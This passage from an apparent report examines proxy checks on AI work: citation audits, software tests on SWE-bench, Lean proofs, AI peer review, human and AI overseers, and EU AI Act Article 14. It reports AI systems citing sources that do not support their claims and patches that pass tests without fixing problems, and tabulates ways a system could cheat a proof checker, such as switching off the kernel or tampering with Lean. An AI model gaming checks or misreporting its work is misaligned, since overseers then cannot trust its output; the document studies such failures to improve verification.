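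Finally, they tried the method on breast cancer patients who had taken one of two drugs known to raise the risk of heart failure. Anthracyclines cause structural damage to the heart that is largely irreversible. Trastuzumab blocks a signalling pathway, and researchers think its effect on the heart is reversible. The model was trained on ECGs from patients who had taken neither drug, and it ranked a patient who would develop heart failure above one who would not about 85% of the time. Without correction, its predictions recovered the effect of anthracyclines better than the effect of trastuzumab. After correction with true outcomes for half of the patients, the estimates for both drugs agreed with a conventional analysis that compared these patients with others receiving different breast cancer treatments. That analysis was not a randomised trial, so it is an imperfect standard. Still, nobody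 could have predicted from the model's accuracy in untreated patients which drug's effect it would recover less well.

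## Citations, software tests and formal proofs as checks on AI work

Dean and colleagues could correct a misleading predictor because they knew what had happened to some of the treated patients. People who check AI work seldom have comparable data about their checks. Researchers have begun to collect such data for two of the most common checks, whether links work and whether code passes its tests, by applying stricter checks to outputs that pass. Formal proof is a much more demanding check, and its weak point is the statement people ask a system to prove.

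### Citations

A cited page may not exist, may be about something else, or may be on the right subject but lack the fact attributed to it. Onweller and colleagues tested for each problem separately. They gave 130 research questions to 14 models with web search and paired the sentences in the resulting reports with the links they cited. Software tried to open each link. An LLM judge, a language model that grades AI output, then assessed whether the page covered the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts, numbers and dates. A sentence failed the test of factual support if the page contradicted it, the page did not mention the fact, or the judge's verdict was uncertain.

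| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
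| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Pixtral Large (open) | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (open) | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B (open) | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Relevance exceeds 80% for each of the eleven proprietary models, so most of the pages that do not support the facts are still on the right subject. The three open models often failed at an earlier stage, producing a properly cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions. GPT-5.4 had one dead link in 2,159 evaluations, so a reviewer who only opened every link would have found almost nothing wrong, although the cited pages failed to support more than half of the facts. The likelihood ratio of a link check on this model is about 1, so a pass gives almost no information about whether the source supports the sentence.

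A hospital choosing between models would want to know whether those with better links also have better-supported facts. This is the trial-level question, with models in place of drugs. GPT-5 Mini has slightly more working links than Claude Opus 4.5 but about half its rate of factual support. Across the eleven proprietary models, the correlation with factual support is about 0.26 for links and 0.58 for relevance. Eleven models are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but both are well below 0.85, which IQWiG requires even the lower end of the confidence interval to reach.

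Onweller and colleagues also varied the limit on how many times two of the models could call a tool such as web search.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues think the models lose track of which source contained which fact as the number of sources grows. Longer searches may also lead a model to make more specific claims, which are harder to support, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations. Someone who watched only the link score while raising the search limit would not have noticed the decline.

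The factual scores depend on the judge, which Onweller and colleagues calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand. They warn that it may still have biases. Their software also treats a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it. Writers often cite that way, but the rule may sometimes check a source against a sentence that the citation wasn't intended to support.

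Dead links are an even weaker guide because they are easy to eliminate. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems, most of them older than Onweller and colleagues' models. Between 3% and 13% of the links had probably never existed, since they did not open and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy. Rao and colleagues then gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their own answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

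The link check can also go wrong. In *OpenBioRQ*, Jeong (2026) audited 4,863 citations that three open-weight models produced while answering biomedical research questions. The first count of invented references was more than ten times too high because the software had mistaken temporary refusals by a busy server for missing records. After correction, 0.7% of the references did not lead to a real record. Jeong contrasts this with a study of mathematical writing by AI in which about 54% of references were invented. The share of references that a link check catches may therefore vary widely between fields.

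An LLM judge then compared each real reference with the claim attached to it, using the paper's title and abstract. It found full support for 37.4%, partial support for 46.7% and no support for 15.9%. A second judge from a different developer found no support for 10.6%. People without medical expertise who checked a sample flagged even fewer references as unsupportive, and they agreed with the judges only weakly to moderately. Jeong therefore treats 15.9% as provisional until medical experts have reviewed the citations.

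Jeong's results look much better than Onweller and colleagues' if partial support counts as a pass (84%) and no better if it counts as a failure (37%). The studies also used different models and questions, but any single figure for "unsupported citations" depends heavily on how the judge treats partial support.

A claim can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. One model in Jeong's audit wrote that a Covid vaccine was about 91% effective and cited a real paper, but the paper was an eye study that never mentions vaccines. The figure was roughly right, and the model named the correct trial in its text. The wrong reference still matters because a reader can't use it to confirm the figure.

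Checking a report's citations also misses the sentences that have none. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, audited public search and research systems as they stood on 27 August 2025. About 58% of the citations from Perplexity's deep research mode supported the statement they were attached to. But it supplied only about one citation for every five statements, and 97.5% of its statements relevant to the question were not supported by any source it listed. For GPT-5's deep research mode, that figure was 12.5%. These results also come from an LLM judge, whose decisions correlated at 0.62 with human decisions on a sample of 100.

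Accurate citations don't establish that a conclusion is right. GPT-5's deep research mode had the most accurate citations in the audit, at 79%, but it presented only one side of two-sided questions 55% of the time. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues did not assess whether any system's answers were right. The pump report could also describe and cite its main trial correctly, but a comparison with injections would not show that pump A is better than pump B.

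### Software tests

A software test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A pass shows that the program handles that input, but not that it handles any other. For this reason, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, distinguish between "plausible" patches, which are code changes that pass the tests, and "correct" patches, which make the software do what it is supposed to do. They also point out that the testing setup can itself fail. In one early system for repairing PHP, the patched program helped determine whether its own tests passed.

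Most of the evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users and developers reported in open-source projects. An AI system receives the problem and the code and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests from the project, including those that came with the developers' own fix. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others check that existing features still work.

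*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of incorrect patches passing a test. Developers of Django, a toolkit for building websites, wanted to change how it gives a password to a database program. The new method accepts only text, so a correct patch has to convert passwords stored in another form, such as a number. The project's test tried only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 AI-written patches passed without the conversion. Each would fail on a numeric password.

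To find more cases like this, Yu and colleagues built software that strengthens the tests in two stages. First, it looks for lines of code that matter to the fix but that no test runs, and a language model writes tests for them. Second, a language model writes deliberately wrong patches that still pass, then writes new tests that catch them. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 leading systems, and the top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

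Some of those rejections may be mistakes, since stricter tests can also reject good patches. Wu and colleagues explain that a test modelled on one developer's fix may require a particular error message or internal structure, even when another solution works just as well. Yu and colleagues tried to find and loosen such tests, again using language models.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes both kinds of error in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Leading models' pass rate on it had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Five engineers reviewed each task that an automated filter had flagged as suspicious. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that demand details the instructions never mention, so a working patch fails. Others have tests that cover too little, so an incomplete patch passes. The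 engineers chose inadequate test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, while OpenAI's AI-assisted review put the figure at 4.1%. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation that other developers use the benchmark.

More tests still cannot show whether a project would want the patch. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study in which four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches for SWE-bench Verified problems. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of them and failed 31. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch (accept it into the project) without knowing who or what had written it.

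METR mixed in 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers evidently disagree about what is good enough, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. An acceptance rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance was on average about 24 percentage points below the benchmark score, and maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

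Failing the tests was more informative than passing them. METR had the maintainers review failed patches for 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid patch for only one problem. The tests on SWE-bench Verified are therefore hoop tests in Collier's sense, though OpenAI's audit suggests that those on SWE-Bench Pro are less reliable even for ruling patches out.

The maintainers rejected patches that did not solve the problem, broke other code, or worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Which of these count as false passes depends on the target claim. A working patch with poor style is a false pass if the claim is that the project can accept the patch as it stands, but not if the claim is only that it fixes the problem. The reasons for rejection also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more patches than its predecessor that passed the tests without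 solving the problem, while the gains from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet were mostly in code quality.

METR lists several reasons for caution. The models had one attempt each, while a human developer would normally revise a patch after feedback. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks and on old problems from only three projects, and they might have recognised some of the human patches. The study covered Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, all released in 2024 or 2025, and METR warns that newer models might do better. It also suspects that better instructions would resolve many of the complaints about quality.

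METR's *Research Update* of August 2025, an earlier and much smaller study, found a similar pattern. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts at 18 tasks. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, including four that had passed, and judged none of them ready to merge. The four that had passed needed an estimated 26 minutes of further work on average. The main function worked in three of these four and in none of the eleven that failed, so the tests did help show whether the code worked. They did not show whether the documentation and formatting were adequate, and patches in both groups often fell short on these.

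The later study *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) tracked 26,283 merged contributions for 90 days and counted how often projects reversed them. Projects reversed contributions from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human ones and those from Devin about 1.3 times as often. For the other three AI systems, the rate was statistically indistinguishable from the human one. Projects therefore do not seem to reverse AI code much more often than human code once they have merged it. This is consistent with METR's findings, because the patches that METR's maintainers would have rejected would not have been merged.

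*Merged, Not Measured* (2026) shows that a merge is also a proxy when a patch is meant to make software run faster. Of 30 merged patches written by AI systems for this purpose, nine produced no significant gain or made the program slower. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests never reached. Most of the tests that came with the merged patches also passed on the old, slow code, so a pass could not have shown that the patch worked. Timing the program before and after the patch would have checked the gain directly, but only one patch in nine came with a speed test.

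### Formal proofs

Mathematicians can write a theorem and its proof in Lean, a programming language precise enough for a small program, called the kernel, to check every step. Unless the kernel has a bug, any theorem whose proof it accepts follows from Lean's axioms, no matter how long the proof is or whether a person or an AI system wrote it. A proof can also establish that a statement holds for every whole number, whereas software tests try only some of a program's possible inputs.

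The kernel checks the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean, which may differ from the theorem they had in mind. The mathematician Terence Tao describes such a case in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (January 2026). A project to formalise results about prime numbers needed an inequality. GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, translated it from ordinary mathematical notation into Lean. AlphaProof, a theorem-proving system from Google DeepMind, then proved the Lean version very quickly.

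The proof was valid, but the statement was wrong. The inequality contained n^(3/2), and Lean had treated the 3 and the 2 as whole numbers. Whole-number division in Lean discards the remainder, so 3/2 became 1 and n^(3/2) became n. For n = 100, the intended expression equals 1,000, but the one in the theorem equals 100. Tao had reviewed the translation and missed the error, partly because he relied on two proxy checks that a wrong statement can pass: Lean accepted it as well formed, and it "looked" right.

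Tao suspects that a person would have been more likely to notice that the result was strangely easy to prove. After someone pointed out the error, the project corrected the statement, deleted the proof and asked for a new one. Tao considers this a minor delay, and adds that someone would have found the mistake anyway when trying to use the inequality in a later step. The final theorem has no later step that could expose a mistake in this way, so people have to make sure that its statement is right.

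Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, had to solve this problem for a benchmark of unsolved maths problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website about Erdős's problems, chose the conjectures for their interest and difficulty. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean.

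Fifty of the Lean statements came from a public library, where contributors had translated the problems. When the library had several versions of a problem, Bloom picked the one that represented it best. Software translated the other 18, and Bloom compared each translation with the original. For problems too vague to translate directly, Bloom chose the reading closest to their spirit, which was usually the hardest.

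Whether a conjecture is true can depend on how its terms are interpreted. In an earlier project, an AI system worked on an Erdős problem about the density of a set of numbers. It disproved the conjecture under one technical meaning of "density" and proved it under another, and a third version is still open. The proof assistant's kernel can confirm both results, but only a mathematician can judge which of them answers Erdős's question.

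Once the statement is fixed, the remaining danger is that a system cheats. A program called Comparator, from the organisation that develops Lean, guards against this. It takes the trusted statement and the submitted proof and applies the following defences, according to Adamczewski and Bloom:

| Way to cheat | Defence |
| --- | --- |
| Tamper with the local copy of Lean or its library | Only the text of the proof leaves the system's workspace, and a clean copy of Lean checks it elsewhere |
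| Prove a theorem that merely resembles the conjecture | The theorem has to match the trusted statement exactly |
| Change a definition so that the statement becomes trivially true | Every definition behind the statement has to match the trusted version |
| Assume the result, or leave a placeholder where the proof should be | Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Switch off the kernel while the proof compiles | Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again from the start |
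| Hide code in the proof that changes the verdict | The proof compiles in a sealed environment, and Comparator reaches its verdict outside it |

Users still have to trust the kernel, Comparator and the sealed environment, but these are the same for every problem. Other benchmarks of open problems rely on a separate checking program for each problem. In July 2026 the organisers of one of them, FrontierMath: Open Problems, removed two problems because their checkers could not reliably recognise a correct solution.

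In Epoch's official run, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, and four other models resolved none. GPT-6 Astra resolved five with larger budgets and repeated attempts. Others have solved more, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 as solved by 29 October 2026. Many of those solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

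One of the five problems shows how little a person now has to check. It dates from 1931, and Erdős described it as perhaps his first serious problem. It concerns sets of n whole numbers between 1 and N in which no two different selections add up to the same total, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős conjectured that N must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. GPT-6 Astra disproved this by showing that N can be smaller than any given fraction of 2^n. Its cheaper successful attempt took 27 hours and cost $405.

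The kernel checks the proof, so nobody has to follow those 27 hours of work to know that it is right. The kernel does not check whether the formal statement matches Erdős's problem, so a mathematician has to read that statement and understand its definitions. It is one line long, and an expert can read it in a few minutes. The word "fixed" needs particular care, because if the translation let the fraction change from one set to the next, the formal statement would be trivially true and a system could prove it without addressing Erdős's problem.

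Tao's case shows that a very good mathematician can misread that sentence, but how often people do so is unknown. Many target claims also have no formal statement. An accountant could express the sums in the pump report's cost table in Lean, but not the claim that pump A is the better buy, because that depends on what happens to patients. Even in mathematics, a proof does not show that a theorem is interesting, which is why Epoch needed Bloom to choose the problems.

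### Integrity and quality in AI peer review

Some scientific journals and conferences now use AI systems to help judge whether papers are sound and whether they are valuable. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, distinguishes two uses of automated checks. Integrity filtering checks whether a paper is what it claims to be, meaning that its references exist, its text is not plagiarised, and its data and code reproduce the numbers it reports. Epistemic filtering, or quality filtering, is an attempt to judge the value of the research from signs a machine can detect.

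Hullman thinks AI systems are well suited to integrity checks, and accepts that a paper can pass them all and still be bad science. Hullman objects to treating signs of quality as if they were as straightforward as integrity checks. Hullman examined 23 recent papers that link research quality to machine-detectable signs, including whether a result holds up on new data, whether it survives changes to the analysis, whether the researchers registered their plans in advance, and whether the result is statistically significant. The papers often show that an AI system can detect a sign, then assume that the sign indicates good research.

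Replication can mislead in both directions, even though it seems the most convincing of these signs. Suppose a new machine-learning method beats its rivals only because some of the test questions were in its training data. Anyone who repeats the experiment will get the same result because they will repeat the flaw. A real improvement may also fail to replicate if the experiment is too small to detect it reliably.

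Checking a result against many versions of the analysis has a similar weakness. The researchers choose which versions to include, and all of them may share the same bad measurement. A result that holds in 90% of the versions is therefore not necessarily 90% likely to be true, though reviewers may read it that way. Rewarding registered plans creates a different problem by favouring research whose questions are easy to specify in advance over exploratory work.

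Hullman also used a statistical model fitted to psychology studies to calculate how much statistical significance and a successful replication would help a reviewer. Both were useful for judging whether an effect was large compared with the noise in the data, but neither improved a reviewer's judgement of whether the effect was in the reported direction.

Hullman therefore wants developers of review tools to write down what each sign is supposed to show and how it should affect a decision. The table gives a slightly shortened version of Hullman's example beside the purchasing officer's link check.

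| What to specify | A result that survives changes to the analysis | Working links in the pump report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim in question | The new technique is better than earlier ones | Pump A is the better buy |
| Sign | Share of analyses that give the same result | Share of links that open |
| Use in the decision | Send fragile results to an expert, and possibly reject them | Return reports with dead links |
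| Assumption that makes it useful | Every analysis is reasonable and addresses the same question | Suppliers who are careless about links are careless about evidence |
| How it can fail | All the analyses share one faulty measurement | Real sources do not compare the two pumps |
| How people may misread it | As the probability that the claim is true | As a sign that someone has checked the evidence |
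| How authors may adapt | They avoid ideas that work only in some settings | The supplier repairs links and changes nothing else |

Filling in a table like this gives other people something specific to dispute, though it does not prove that a sign is useful. The hospital could test the fourth row by comparing reports with and without dead links.

Other researchers want a moratorium on AI reviews until tests show that authors cannot game them. Hullman expects authors to adapt to any sign that affects decisions, so that condition could never be met. A more common proposal is to let AI systems raise flags and leave the decision to human reviewers. Hullman doubts this would solve the problem either, because flags affect what reviewers pay attention to, and people who lack time or expertise tend to rely on flags too much. Reviewers are also unlikely to work out what a flag implies about a paper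 if the tool's developers cannot explain it.

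## What human reviewers look at, and what rules ask of them

Hullman's doubts about human reviewers apply well beyond peer review. Many organisations rely on a person to approve AI work, and that person decides what to check and when to stop. Psychologists have studied why people settle for an easy proxy, and recent experiments show what people do when they review AI answers.

### Why the easy attribute takes over

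Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick (2002), in *Representativeness Revisited*, called the basic mechanism attribute substitution. When people have to judge a hard-to-assess attribute, they instead judge a related one that comes to mind more easily, often without noticing the switch.

One of their main examples is an experiment that Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1973. They described a graduate student called Tom W., who was orderly, liked neat systems and had little feeling for other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each, and another ranked them by how likely he was to be studying them. The average rankings correlated at 0.97, so people asked about likelihood were in effect judging similarity. A third group estimated how many students each field had. A field's size should greatly affect how likely Tom was to be studying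 it, but the likelihood judgements correlated with the size estimates at −0.65.

The purchasing officer is in the same position. She would find it hard to judge whether pump A is the better buy, but she can easily judge whether the report looks careful, and forty working links seem to settle that.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simulated cockpit, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

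Accounting researchers describe a slower process called surrogation, in which managers come to treat a measure of a goal as the goal itself. In the experiments in *Lost in Translation* (Jongwoon Choi, Gary Hecht and William Tayler, 2012), people played managers whose pay depended on how well they carried out a strategy. Those paid on a single measure were more likely to confuse it with the strategy than those paid on several. A hospital that rated its officers on the share of reports with verified links would encourage the same confusion.

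*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) collects signs of these habits among people who use and supervise AI systems. Users have taken fluent writing or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers have assumed that code is correct because it passes its tests, and that a system will do what its written plan describes. People who have to approve one step after another develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention to what they approve.

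### What people do with references

Most people who use chatbots believe they check the answers. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time, while 39 people said they never did and 14 said they always did. The most common methods included looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources.

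In one observational study, students rarely checked chatbots' references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and recorded how they used the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for moving the cursor over a reference and 12% for clicking on one. Average satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, including for systems with poor references. Twelve students are too few to estimate a rate for the public, and the systems dated from July 2025. But the students had been told to judge accuracy, so ordinary users may well click less.

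Unopened links can still affect what people believe. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users. One felt that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", even though chatbots had given him links to fake websites. Another took a high-confidence label to mean that the chatbot had already double-checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to.

Researchers who review each other's papers have more expertise and a clearer duty. But in a survey reported in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 23 of the 30 reviewers who responded did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fabricated one. Authors were hardly more careful. Of 94 respondents, 39 pasted reference entries into their papers without checking them, and 13 of the 75 who used AI tools had cited AI-suggested papers without reading them. Of the 94, 86 held authors mainly responsible for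 accurate citations, so reviewers were relying on authors who relied in turn on a database or a chatbot. These answers are self-reported, and Xu and colleagues expect that respondents exaggerated their diligence.

Selective checking can be sensible. The 12 reviewers whom Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* concentrated on citations used to establish a paper's research gap or compare it with rival work, and skipped the background. One thought that only three to five of a paper's hundred citations might matter. Reading those few sources is a much better check on the paper's main claim than opening all hundred links. But this method depends on knowing the field. Another reviewer said that 90% of citations cannot be verified without that knowledge.

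Fang and colleagues examined the reviewer guidelines of six leading venues in AI and human-computer interaction. Most venues told reviewers to consider how a paper relates to earlier work, but none explained how to judge whether a citation supports the claim it is cited for.

A letter published in 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients treated with narcotics. Other authors have cited it more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. Fang and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis that found fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter covered only hospital patients. A check on whether the reference exists would have passed every citation of it, because the letter is real.

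### Full sources, passages and explanations

If reviewers won't read whole sources, a system can give them something shorter. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested how the material people are given affects the errors they catch. They showed 162 members of the public answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from three articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. The researchers had planted plausible errors in about 30% of the answers. One group could open the full article, another saw the three passages that best matched the answer, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer without the article.

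| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Accepted answers that were right | 89% | 91% | 79% |

The last three rows follow from the two above them. With 30% of answers wrong,

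share of wrong answers accepted = (0.3 + share accepted − share judged correctly) ÷ 0.6

People who saw the explanation missed about three in five errors, more than twice as many as people who had the article. They were just as confident in their judgements and had more trust in the system that produced the answers.

Most of this is not visible in the overall accuracy figures, and the differences between those figures were not statistically significant. The explanation group made up for many of its missed errors by rejecting hardly any correct answers. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, that group would have scored about 95%, against 90% for the group with the article, while still missing three out of five errors.

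The design made the explanation unusually persuasive. The researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer whether it was right or wrong, though some explanations still included objections. A model instructed to look for faults might have helped more. Participants also had no stake in the data, and Irons and colleagues suggest that professional curators might be less ready to accept an explanation. The harm was concentrated in lists and summaries, and the three groups were about equally accurate on simple facts such as a location.

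Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld had offered a general account of such results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They reviewed experiments in which people made decisions with AI advice, and noted that adding an explanation rarely made the person and the system together perform better than either alone. They argued that an explanation helps only to the extent that it makes the advice easier to verify. For example, anyone can follow a line drawn through a maze and see whether it crosses a wall. But a fluent account of why an answer is right usually doesn't make the answer easier to check, since the reader still has to find the evidence and compare it with the answer.

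Irons and colleagues' results fit this argument well. The passages showed people the evidence and left the decision to them, whereas the explanation supplied a decision. But a passage can't show that something is missing from every source, and the problem in the pump report is that none of the forty sources compares the two pumps.

### When the overseer is another AI system

Organisations increasingly ask one AI system to check another, and a detailed explanation can then have the opposite effect. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models oversee an assistant on 19 tasks. In each task, the assistant recommended a restaurant that had to meet several requirements. The recommendation either was right or broke exactly one requirement, and the overseer always had the customer review that exposed any fault. The researchers varied the trace, an account of the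 steps the assistant had supposedly taken, from none to a long one in which the assistant claimed to have verified every requirement.

The overseers caught almost every error with or without a trace. But they rejected more correct recommendations as the trace became more detailed, from 39% with no trace to 60% with a requirement-by-requirement account.

Chen and colleagues analysed this with signal detection theory, which separates an overseer's ability to tell right work from wrong from its readiness to reject. Let H be the share of wrong work rejected, F the share of right work rejected, and z the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve:

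d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to reject. The same formulas apply to Irons and colleagues' participants, but the values below are rough because they come from group averages.

| | Wrong work rejected | Right work rejected | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People with the full article | 74% | 9% | 1.97 | 0.35 |
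| People with passages | 81% | 16% | 1.87 | 0.07 |
| People with an AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 1.83 | 1.15 |
| AI overseers, no trace | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| AI overseers, detailed trace | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |

The tasks were too different to compare people with AI overseers directly. Within each study, though, the explanation barely changed sensitivity (d′) but substantially shifted the response criterion (c), making people much more inclined to accept and AI overseers more inclined to reject.

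A likely reason for the difference is that people in the explanation group saw only the explanation, while the AI overseers always had the decisive review in front of them. Chen and colleagues point out that their experiment therefore cannot show whether a confident trace would hide an error that is harder to find.

The effect also varied between models. With the longest trace, Qwen3-Next-80B's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while two Claude Opus models changed much less. Many of the mistaken rejections happened because the overseer could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labelling each review with its restaurant cut the odds of a mistaken rejection by about two-thirds. Fok and Weld would predict this, because a label makes the evidence easier to use, while a trace is only a claim that someone has used it. Even with labels, longer traces made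 three of the five models reject more correct work.

Such false alarms are a problem when the AI overseer is meant to reduce human reviewers' workload, since rejected work usually goes back to them. Chen and colleagues calculated that, with equal numbers of right and wrong recommendations, the detailed trace was worth having only if a missed error was about fifteen times as harmful as a false alarm.

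### Doctors who approve AI drafts

Several American health systems use AI to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician then edits, sends or discards the drafts. In *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, Patricia Garcia and colleagues (2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks. On average, the clinicians used the drafts for 20% of their replies. They spent no less time on messages, though they reported less exhaustion. The low rate suggests these clinicians were selective, but the study did not measure whether the replies they sent were correct.

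Joshua Biro and colleagues (2025) tested this in a simulation, described in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. Twenty primary care doctors answered patient messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two-thirds of the errors on average, and only one doctor dealt with all four. They sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Doctors may take less care in a simulation than with their own patients, but these doctors were experts working in their own field, and they approved every reply.

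### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, developers must design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use (the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the text with a summary). These overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override or stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, which is named in the law.

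These duties do not yet apply. They were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A system that writes purchasing reports for a hospital would probably belong to neither group.

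For most systems, Article 14 requires that someone be in a position to check the system's conclusions, but not that anyone verify them or sign off on them. A developer could comply by providing clear instructions, a warning about over-reliance and a working stop button, even if the overseer then approved every output unread. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak protection. The students in the cockpit experiment had accurate gauges in front of them and still followed the aid.

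Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, warn that terms such as "human oversight" are vague enough for an organisation to include a person merely to "check a box". In their view, oversight needs someone who understands the system well enough to detect its failures. Mitchell and colleagues add that oversight rules list what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether anyone could do it at every decision.

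Article 14 comes closest to requiring a verified conclusion in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, with some exceptions in law enforcement, migration and border control. This rule concerns the target claim itself, that the person in the picture is the person in the database.

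How much the second person adds depends on how independently the two work. Suppose each accepts 60% of wrong matches, the rate at which Irons and colleagues' explanation group accepted wrong answers. If their mistakes were unrelated, 36% of wrong matches would get past both. If the same high similarity score persuaded both, the figure could stay close to 60%.

### What courts ask of lawyers

Courts already hold lawyers accountable for AI-assisted work, mostly under rules that predate the technology. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that they have made a reasonable inquiry, that the filing's legal arguments have a basis in law, and that its factual claims have or are likely to have supporting evidence.

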